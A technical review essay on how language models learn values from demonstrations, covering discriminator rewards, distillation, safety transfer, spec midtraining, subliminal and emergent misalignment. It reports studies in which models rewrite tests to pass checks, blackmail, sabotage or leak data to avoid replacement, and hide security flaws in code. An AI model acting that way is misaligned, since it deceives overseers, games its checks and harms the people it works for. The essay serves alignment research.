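A program can test whether a bug fix works, but not whether the programmer would recognise the result as their own code. Damani and colleagues use an automatic check for the first and demonstrations for the second. Their method, VARL, gives this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(φ(answer))

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations rather than the model. A correct answer gets more reward the more it resembles the demonstrations, and a wrong answer gets none, even if it looks human. As in GAIL, the discriminator keeps training alongside the model.

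For bug fixing, the demonstrations were 22,000 human fixes to faulty Python programs. A model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Supervised fine-tuning produced small, human-looking edits that often failed to fix the bug. VARL raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone, and kept the edits about as small as people's.

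Training on the discriminator's score without the tests did not improve accuracy. All 22,000 fixes were meant to make a program work, but the discriminator learned the size of the edits rather than whether the programs ran. A system that had learned the purpose of the demonstrations should have done better.

For stories, the check was whether another language model judged the story better than a person's. VARL raised the share of wins from 2% to 22%. Training on that judgment alone produced slightly more wins, but over half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.

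The third task has a deliberately flawed check. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution, so it can pass by rewriting the test. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this check alone, it stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the tests. With VARL, accuracy on the original tests rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a sound check, and the model cheated in only 1% of its answers. Cheating became more common early in training, then declined. Damani and colleagues suggest that once the model cheated often, the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign that an answer came from the model.

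The demonstrations came from another language model, and 10% of them also contained cheating, so exact matching can't explain the trained model's 1% cheating rate. A perfect discriminator would score cheating above honest work whenever cheating was rarer in the model's answers than in the demonstrations, which would push the rate back up towards 10%. The actual discriminator presumably learned what most demonstrations had in common, which helped here but would also remove good behaviour that was rare in the demonstrations.

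Damani and colleagues also tried the usual remedy, a KL penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, and the model still cheated more than 96% of the time. They attribute this to the penalty applying to tokens, when cheating is a property of the whole answer. But the penalties were also very weak. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats in 5% of its answers. A model that always cheats, in the same ways, has a KL divergence from it of only log 20 = 3.0. At the largest penalty coefficient tried, 0.01, that lowers the reward by 0.03, while passing the test adds 1. So the experiment doesn't rule out that a far stronger penalty would have worked, with some loss of accuracy.

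In this method, φ is whatever the designer gives the discriminator as input. For stories, it was a short description of plot, style and tone, written by another model. When the discriminator was given the stories themselves, it relied heavily on their length, which rose and fell as the model was trained to increase its reward. For the bug fixes and number puzzles, φ removed the model's reasoning and kept only the final answer. The discriminator therefore does not reward the model for reasoning like a person, and a fix that looks right can come from reasoning that no programmer would accept.

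### Eight features that a person can read

PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, does not check whether responses are correct. It describes each response with eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five describe the mix of topics, and one is the length. The discriminator is a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights that a designer can inspect. The reward is log D, where D is the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration.

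The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from people, and each was written for either an adult or a child. A language model judged the trained model's answers against those of the original, which had 3 billion parameters. Leaving out ties, the trained model won this often:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
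| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the two scores | 73.8% | not reported |

With plenty of demonstrations, PARED couldn't replace supervised fine-tuning, but it did improve the fine-tuned model. It did so by learning which combination of features distinguished the demonstrations. The method in the last row uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores but maximises their average, which made the fine-tuned model worse. The result didn't hold for a second model, where maximising the scores after fine-tuning won 75.9% of the time and PARED won 61.8%.

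When PARED started from the original model, the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations fell by about 69%. The distance grew in the runs that started from a fine-tuned model, but those runs had higher win rates, so closer matching does not explain the best result.

The readable weights helped Wiliński and colleagues find a fault in the discriminator, which gave length a positive weight because GPT-5.1's answers were longer than the untrained model's. When they froze the discriminator and trained the fine-tuned model against it, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. Refitting the discriminator during training kept the answers near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%.

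Removing length from the list worked almost as well. The model then won 83.7% of the time with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. A designer can therefore stop an imitator from exploiting a feature by updating the feature's weight or by not rewarding the feature at all, but the second option is safe only if nobody minds what happens to that feature.

Of the three methods, PARED leaves the most statistics unmatched. Honesty, for instance, counts only if the model that scores helpfulness gives false statements lower scores. All three methods compare one response at a time, so the imitator with mixed views on privacy and honesty would pass every comparison.

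### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning already infers a reward. They prove that its objective is the same as that of IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns action values instead of rewards. The proof assumes that each token has a deterministic result, that later rewards are not discounted and that the method adds no penalty favouring some rewards over others.

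The argument treats the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens as action values. The equations of maximum causal entropy, in which V is the value of a state, then give:

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When we add this up over a response, the values in the middle cancel, so the log-probability of the whole response is its total reward minus V of the prompt. Raising the probability of the demonstrations is therefore the same as finding a reward that favours them.

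The result is correct, but less can be inferred from it about the writer's intent than it might seem. The equation is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a noisy demonstrator, with the noise level and the discount factor both set to 1, so it leaves the same ambiguity, including the possibility that the writer's only goal was to write what they wrote. For a prompt unlike any in the data, the reward comes from how the network generalises, as the policy does.

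Li and colleagues also train the fine-tuned model further on its own text, rewarding each token by how much more probable the fine-tuned model makes it than a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning does. In one example, a wrong digit in a calculation of overtime pay gets a low reward while the correct steps around it don't. Across four models and three sets of prompts, the model trained this way beat the original fine-tuned model in 55% to 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

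When the reward left out the halfway model's log-probability, the win rate fell to between 40% and 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a reward made from them alone favours short answers. But subtracting the halfway model's log-probability isn't potential shaping, because it leaves the difference between two inferred rewards, which is roughly what the second half of training added. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model contains a useful training signal, but it gives little direct support to the reward in the theorem.

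### Text from the teacher and text from the student

When the demonstrator is a language model, training a student on it is called distillation. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to predict it, so the student is again trained only on the teacher's prefixes. Zhao and colleagues warn that a student may match the teacher's outputs on such data without acquiring whatever made them reliable. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities at each point. This resembles DAgger with a demonstrator that can be queried as often as needed. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which on-policy distillation was faster and more effective.

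Off-policy distillation usually minimises forward KL, which averages over the teacher's text, while on-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which averages over the student's. The difference matters for safety. If the teacher refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time and the student refuses it 70% of the time, the forward KL is 0.35 and the reverse KL is 1.46, because reverse KL weights the student's compliance by how often the student complies. *PolicyAlign* (2026) chooses reverse KL for this reason, as its aim is to stop the student giving bad answers rather than to reproduce every good answer the teacher might give.

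If a teacher supplies its full probabilities, either direction of KL divergence can be used on anyone's text. DAgger, for example, uses forward KL in states that the imitator reached.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a student has more than one teacher, the best student under forward KL gives each response the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. Under reverse KL, the best student uses their weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This also applies to ordinary distillation when training holds the student close to its starting point, because the original model then acts as a second teacher.

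Suppose there are ten possible responses, one of them correct. An expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the correct one a probability of 99%. The other teacher has a weight of 0.1. The student's probability of responding correctly is then:

| The other teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every response 10% | 90% | 98% |
| Gives the correct response 10⁻³⁰ and the rest equal shares | 89% | 6% |

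Reverse KL preserves the expert's knowledge when a teacher is uninformative, but a confidently wrong teacher can override the expert even with a small weight. A whole response can plausibly have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, since 30 tokens with probability one tenth each are enough.

Long responses bring another problem, because a student can fit its objective perfectly and still begin badly. In an example by Di and colleagues, the expert chooses the right first token 99% of the time and then continues confidently, but after the wrong first token it gives two options equal probability at every later step. The other teacher, again with a weight of 0.1, gives both options equal probability at every step. The geometric mean flattens the expert's probabilities, which raises the combined probability of the many unlikely responses that begin with the wrong token. With 40 tokens, the best student under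 reverse KL starts correctly 85% of the time, compared with 94% under forward KL. Beyond 67 tokens, the reverse-KL student is more likely to start with the wrong token than the right one. Real teachers seldom split their probability so evenly.

### Passing on safety

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model can learn a teacher model's safety in a form that survives later fine-tuning. Developers usually wait until after a model's main training to train it to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning on something harmless can undo this. The developers of the teacher, SafeLM, built safety into its main training by rewriting unsafe web pages as safe discussions, refusals and educational articles. SafeLM kept refusing after later fine-tuning, but it was much less capable than an ordinary model of its size.

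The students started from an ordinary model with the same 1.7 billion parameters. All of them also received the usual safety training. Shang and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the proportion of harmful requests that a model complies with, then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics problems and measured it again:

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | Rise in points |
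|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM after the usual safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 |
| Usual safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| Off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 |
| On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| On-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained model | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 |

Before training on mathematics, the two students of SafeLM had similar refusal rates. Afterwards, one complied with harmful requests three times as often as the other. Two imitators can therefore match a demonstrator about equally well on a test yet differ in ways that affect their behaviour after later training. The last row shows that the on-policy method isn't enough without the right teacher. The on-policy student also kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on four tests, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM.

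Shang and colleagues looked at the points where the original model wrote harmful words in response to harmful prompts. On-policy distillation cut the probability of those words far more than off-policy distillation did, nearly to SafeLM's level. The researchers explain that SafeLM seldom writes harmful passages, so its text gives a student no practice in recovering from them. The same gap exists in Flores's recordings, where the spills are missing.

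The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of whose text was scored, because the off-policy student trained on forward KL and the on-policy student on reverse KL. A student trained on its own text with forward KL would have shown which change mattered. The experiment also used only one safety-pretrained teacher. The benefit was smaller for larger students from another model family. For one with 8 billion parameters, attack success after training on mathematics was 11.9%, against 16.7% with the usual safety training. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the mathematics with harmful examples, the on-policy student did no better than one with only the usual safety training, while SafeLM stayed much safer, so the student had acquired some of the teacher's robustness but not everything that produced it.

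On-policy training can also give the teacher unfamiliar text to continue. *EOPSA* (2026) studies a version in which the teacher is the student model with written safety guidelines added to its prompt. If the student has begun to comply with a harmful request, the teacher has to continue from that beginning, and its guidance breaks down later in the response. The guidelines also change the teacher's style, so the student learns much that is unrelated to safety.

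### Text written once, before training

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, asked whether the student has to keep writing new text as it learns. They tested an alternative in which the student answers every prompt once before training, the teacher scores those answers, and the student trains on that fixed set. By the end of training on mathematics problems, this method beat full on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and was up to 11.4 times as fast.

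The fixed text helped more when the two models were less alike before training. Zhao, Fu and colleagues compared the 64 tokens each model rated most likely at every point in the student's answers, and found a correlation of −0.73 between the lists' overlap and the advantage of the fixed text. They suggest that a student unlike its teacher drifts into long, repetitive answers as it trains, and that the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to continuing text it would never have written. The untrained student's answers are shorter and closer to what the teacher would write.

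Cutting answers short didn't solve the problem, because the student got no guidance on the later stages of its reasoning. Using a fixed set of the teacher's answers was worse than using the student's own, which supports the original case against off-policy distillation. The fixed set failed when the untrained student was too weak to produce sensible answers. So the best text to score seems to be text that the student could plausibly write and the teacher can still sensibly continue, which may differ from what the student currently writes.

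These tests measured skill at mathematics and some programming. Shang and colleagues compared only text from the teacher and text from the current student, so nobody knows yet whether a fixed set would pass on safety as well. It might, because the untrained student's answers to harmful requests include many of the mistakes that most need correcting.

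## Language-model experiments on which values are learned

If two values would lead to the same demonstrations, matching the demonstrations can't determine which one an imitator learns. An experimenter can still train a model on them and see which value it acts on in other situations. Nearly all the fine-tuning in the experiments below is behavioural cloning with the log loss, so the matched statistic stays the same. The experiments instead vary what the model read beforehand, whether the demonstrator gave reasons, or which model wrote the text.

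### The same cheese, different values

Companies that build language models often write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how they want a model to behave. They then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the spec. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before this fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

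Their simplest experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a pretrained model with no chat training. One copy was first trained on documents that attributed the assistant's taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed it to a preference for things associated with American culture. Both were then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

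When Li and colleagues trained models on the documents and general chat data but left out the cheese conversations, the models showed the intended values less strongly. So the cheese conversations contributed to the effect, although they couldn't have determined which value each model learned.

Bayes' rule shows how both can be true. Suppose a model weighs four hypotheses about the assistant it is learning to imitate, and then sees ten choices of a cheap American cheese over an expensive foreign one. Under the first three hypotheses the assistant makes each such choice with probability 0.95, and under the last with probability 0.5. With invented starting probabilities, the calculation is:

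| The assistant | Before | Probability of the ten choices | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers affordable things | 10% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Prefers American things | 1% | 0.60 | 6% |
| Likes these cheeses and nothing more | 5% | 0.60 | 31% |
| Has no preference | 84% | 0.001 | 1% |

The demonstrations nearly rule out an assistant with no preference. They leave the other three hypotheses in the same 10:1:5 ratio as before, and a thousand more choices of the same kind wouldn't change it. Documents that make affordability more plausible from the start would change the ratio.

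It is useful to think of a neural network as a Bayesian learner, although it doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule. Its prior is whatever makes it likely, before it sees the demonstrations, to generalise from them in one way rather than another. For a language model, this includes its earlier training, its architecture and the training algorithm.

### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues also tested agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to preserve itself or protect its goals. In their test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Each demonstration was an ordinary conversation with one question and one answer. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model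 with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means.

The average rates of misaligned behaviour were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen3-32B, training on demonstrations with reasoning produced most of the improvement without any documents. The documents had also discussed self-preservation at length, so the test's subject was familiar, although handling email with software tools was new to the fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that a model can act on principles it has read about, but weaker evidence that it would handle a problem its designers hadn't thought of.

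The advantage of the documents also depends on the number of demonstrations, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents as well needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result. But with the largest sets, Qwen3-32B trained only on demonstrations with reasoning caught up with the version also trained on the documents, and both came close to zero misalignment. Perhaps enough demonstrations with reasoning teach the same things as the documents, or the test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference.

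The content of the documents mattered too. Li and colleagues extended a spec of five rules with either explanations of the values behind each rule or an equal length of detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone. They differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harm, which Qwen2.5-32B did in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

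Training on other documents has worked less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. It then trained both copies on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations or agentic tasks. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

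OpenAI's weaker effect doesn't contradict the cheese result, because the experiments differed in two ways, either of which could explain it. First, OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its models had no demonstrations of good conduct for the documents to explain. In terms of the table, its researchers changed the starting probabilities but never showed the ten choices. Second, OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs in various situations rather than the model's own principles.

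Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash and tried both documents and demonstrations. The demonstrations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and the documents helped on most of them. Each test differed from the training data in some major way. Getting the documents to work took weeks, and early versions of the model could list the intended values but did not reliably act on them.

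The same team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so they wrote demonstrations of this. Each demonstration was reasonable, but together they made clarifying questions far too common. The model learned how often the assistant asked for clarification but not when asking was useful, and it began to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?"

### Demonstrations that include reasons

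Anthropic found agentic misalignment in its Claude models and tried to remove it through training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured it with three scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

They first generated similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, which a model receives before a conversation. The most effective instructions asked the assistant to think carefully about its role, be transparent and respect established rules. The researchers removed the instructions before training, but the answers still discussed ethics instead of just avoiding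 the harmful option. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset of a different kind did equally well. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools and faces no temptation itself, gives advice. The model trained on it also scored best overall on an older, broader test of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

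These experiments matched the same statistic and differed only in the recordings. If a designer had summarised each of the first two sets by one feature, the proportion of transcripts in which the assistant gave in to temptation, both would have scored zero. Yet the first set led to a rate of 15% and the second to 3%. A feature average based only on the decision would therefore not capture what made the second set work.

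The reasons themselves may not have been responsible, because the extra instructions could also have changed the length, tone and general quality of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results, which rules out the number of transcripts as the explanation but not the amount or quality of the text. For the advice set, leaving out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting therefore had a large effect, but it isn't clear which of its changes mattered. A better control would give the assistant equally long and well-written reasons unrelated to ethics.

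Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem mainly to gaps in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of conversations without tools. They suggest that in a dramatic scenario with tools, the model instead relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were about the test scenarios. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

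The improvement in the Claude experiment survived later reinforcement learning, whereas the effects OpenAI measured mostly faded. But the later training rewarded harmless behaviour in the Claude experiment and correct reasoning and code in OpenAI's, so the two experiments tested different kinds of persistence.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents taught Claude facts about its constitution better than question-and-answer conversations with the same content. Such comparisons are hard to make fair. For example, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study that taught models compassion for animals, reports training one model on documents with 5.12 million relevant tokens and another on answers with only about 0.19 million.

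### Learning to like owls from numbers

A student model can also acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, in its system prompt, that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
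2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 sequences of numbers, discard any answer that isn't in the right format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these sequences, without the prompt about owls.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student named owls over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt, or from one told to love another animal, showed no similar increase.

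Misalignment, a more worrying trait, also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. They had it write number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct ones with no sign of misalignment, the figure was about 8%, and some of the student's answers recommended murder.

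A student didn't reliably acquire a preference from a teacher based on a different model, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial weights. This dependence on a shared starting point counts against the idea that the numbers contain hidden references to owls, because another capable model should be able to learn from such references too. Putting the same sequences into a model's prompt, without training on them, had no effect.

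### Why the starting weights matter

A model with two adjustable weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows how this can happen. The model's preference for owls is a, and its tendency to write a certain number is a + b. Raising a to 1 turns the model into a teacher, and also raises its tendency to write that number to 1.

A student with the same starting weights now trains only to match the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, raises a and b equally because each has the same effect on the numbers. The student ends with a = b = 0.5, which matches the teacher's numbers perfectly and gives the student half of the teacher's liking for owls. Weights of a = 0 and b = 1 would also have matched the numbers perfectly, without any liking for owls, but training from that starting point doesn't lead to them. In a different model, the liking for owls might depend on a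 third weight that doesn't affect the numbers, and training to match the numbers would leave that weight unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher takes one small training step from the shared starting weights, and the student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher on any inputs at all, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's. For a squared-error loss, let Δ be the teacher's change in weights and let J describe how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to each weight. The student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, so:

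(student's step) · Δ ∝ ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Unless this is zero, the student also improves at whatever the teacher's step was meant to improve.

They tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the teacher some extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained it on digits as usual. They then trained the student to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student became good at recognising digits without training on any digits or labels, but only if it started with the same weights as the teacher or had first learned to behave like the untrained teacher.

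The theorem doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It covers a single small training step, while real students take many, and it assumes that the teacher was made by training. In the main owl experiment the teacher was a prompted model, although Cloud and colleagues found similar results with fine-tuned teachers.

### Whether the numbers contain the trait

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) showed that the number sequences contain information about the teacher's prompt for anyone who has the right model. If the model's weights stay fixed and only the system prompt varies, lowering the log loss lowers the forward KL divergence between the model's answers under the true prompt and its answers under a candidate prompt, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Under mild conditions, only the true prompt brings that divergence to zero.

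They used this to search for the prompt. Their program first finds a set of artificial inputs that makes the numbers more probable. It then asks the model to put those inputs into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The average loss per token was 0.516 under the model's default prompt, 0.437 under the recovered prompts and 0.410 under the true ones.

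The signal is very hard to detect without the model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish sequences written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The owl case differs from the cheese case, where the conversations contained nothing that favoured affordability over patriotism and the earlier documents determined which value the model learned. The number sequences do favour owls, but only relative to a particular model, and even then a student can match the numbers without learning the trait. The true prompt fits the numbers better than any other prompt, but many settings of the weights may fit them equally well, as with a = 0 and b = 1. Hu and colleagues recovered the trait even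 from data that had failed to change a student's preferences. Training only the part of the student that represents individual tokens then produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it.

This suggests another explanation for part of the result in *Teaching Claude Why*. For the advice set, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers under hidden instructions to follow its constitution, and the students trained on those answers were also Claude Sonnet 4. These students may have picked up the influence of the hidden instructions through the shared weights, as well as learning from the ethical arguments in the answers. Training an unrelated model on the same transcripts would help separate the two explanations.

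### Replications and disputes

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found it weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In Qwen, preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The proportion of answers naming Donald Trump rose from 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher to 78%. For elephants, dogs and tigers, however, Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. Chess moves transmitted preferences too, though less strongly than numbers.

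*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight new tasks, though it was again uneven. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student also drifts towards traits similar to the teacher's, such as related colours.

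Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. But they used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When the rate is tuned separately for each rank, low ranks also transmit the trait. High ranks and full fine-tuning do too when given many more distinct examples, so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA.

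Nief and colleagues also found that a student's learned preference can disappear when the system prompt changes, which makes it very different from a value that an agent pursues everywhere. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt in place, the best student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favourite animal. With a prompt that called it Qwen, the figure was below 1%.

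To trace how the trait builds up, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how much more probable each sequence was under the teacher's hidden prompt than under neutral prompts. At the start of training, this gap correlated only weakly with the effect of a single example (0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated much more strongly with the student's drift towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85), which suggests that many small effects add up. Penalising this drift cut the transfer of malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy on the number task, but the designer has to know which trait to guard against.

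*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides more evidence that the weights affect transfer in ways unrelated to meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share weights, if the text is richer than a list of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin passed between different model families through normal-looking text. This may be a different process from transfer through numbers, because ordinary prose can contain faint differences in emphasis that any model could learn from. The effect can also extend to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number sequences to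 interpret prompts for an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often.

### When one bad habit spreads

The insecure-code teacher is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests, each containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o without this training gave none. The more capable GPT-4.1, after the same training, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

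In one control experiment, the answers contained the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the demonstrated actions were the same and only the states before them differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises the intent it attributes to the assistant. An assistant that hides flaws in someone's program seems to wish them harm, whereas one that supplies flaws on request is being helpful.

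This is much like the cheese example. The insecure code fits two kinds of assistant equally well: one that writes bad code but is otherwise normal, and one that is generally malicious. The models often moved towards the second. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment even when they started from a pretrained model that had not been trained to be a helpful assistant, though they had to embed their questions in code to get usable answers.

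*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations of why training a model to write insecure code also changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. On the inference account, the model treats the training data as evidence about who is speaking. It already has a general representation of different kinds of speaker, and changing this representation affects its answers on every subject. On the accumulation account, the wider change is a side effect of training, because some of the weights that help the model write insecure code also affect unrelated behaviour.

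Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model's internal activity differed between the two readings largely along the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding activity along those directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

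This is strong evidence that broad misalignment depends on something the model already contained, but weaker evidence for the inference account in particular. Blocking the directions also stopped the model learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the broad effect may have vanished simply because the model learned little from the data. This model's answers also didn't show the difference that perceived intent is supposed to explain. The versions trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. However, spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment, which favours the inference account. That increase is expected if bad conduct in several fields is better evidence of a speaker's character than bad conduct in one.

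Other recent work also examines how the model's state before fine-tuning affects what it learns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can be used to predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) finds that fine-tuning strengthens existing features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Training on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers derived from the same content did. That makes sense if the model attributes the documents to other people and the answers to itself, although the answers were also closer in format to the test.

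*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) connects the problem to training a model against its own beliefs. This would also fit the inference account, because a wrong answer can be dishonest only if whoever gives it knows the right one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) is more sceptical of persona-based explanations, which it considers too dependent on subjectively defined changes to a model's internals. It instead examines whether the spread would be surprising, given how the original model represents the training examples and the test questions.

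In all of these explanations, the prior connects one kind of conduct to another. The insecure code contains no opinions about dictators, so none of its statistics, whether of actions, visits or features, could link insecure code to such opinions. The model presumably learned the link from text it was trained on earlier, in which people who sabotage others in one way tend to be unpleasant in other ways.

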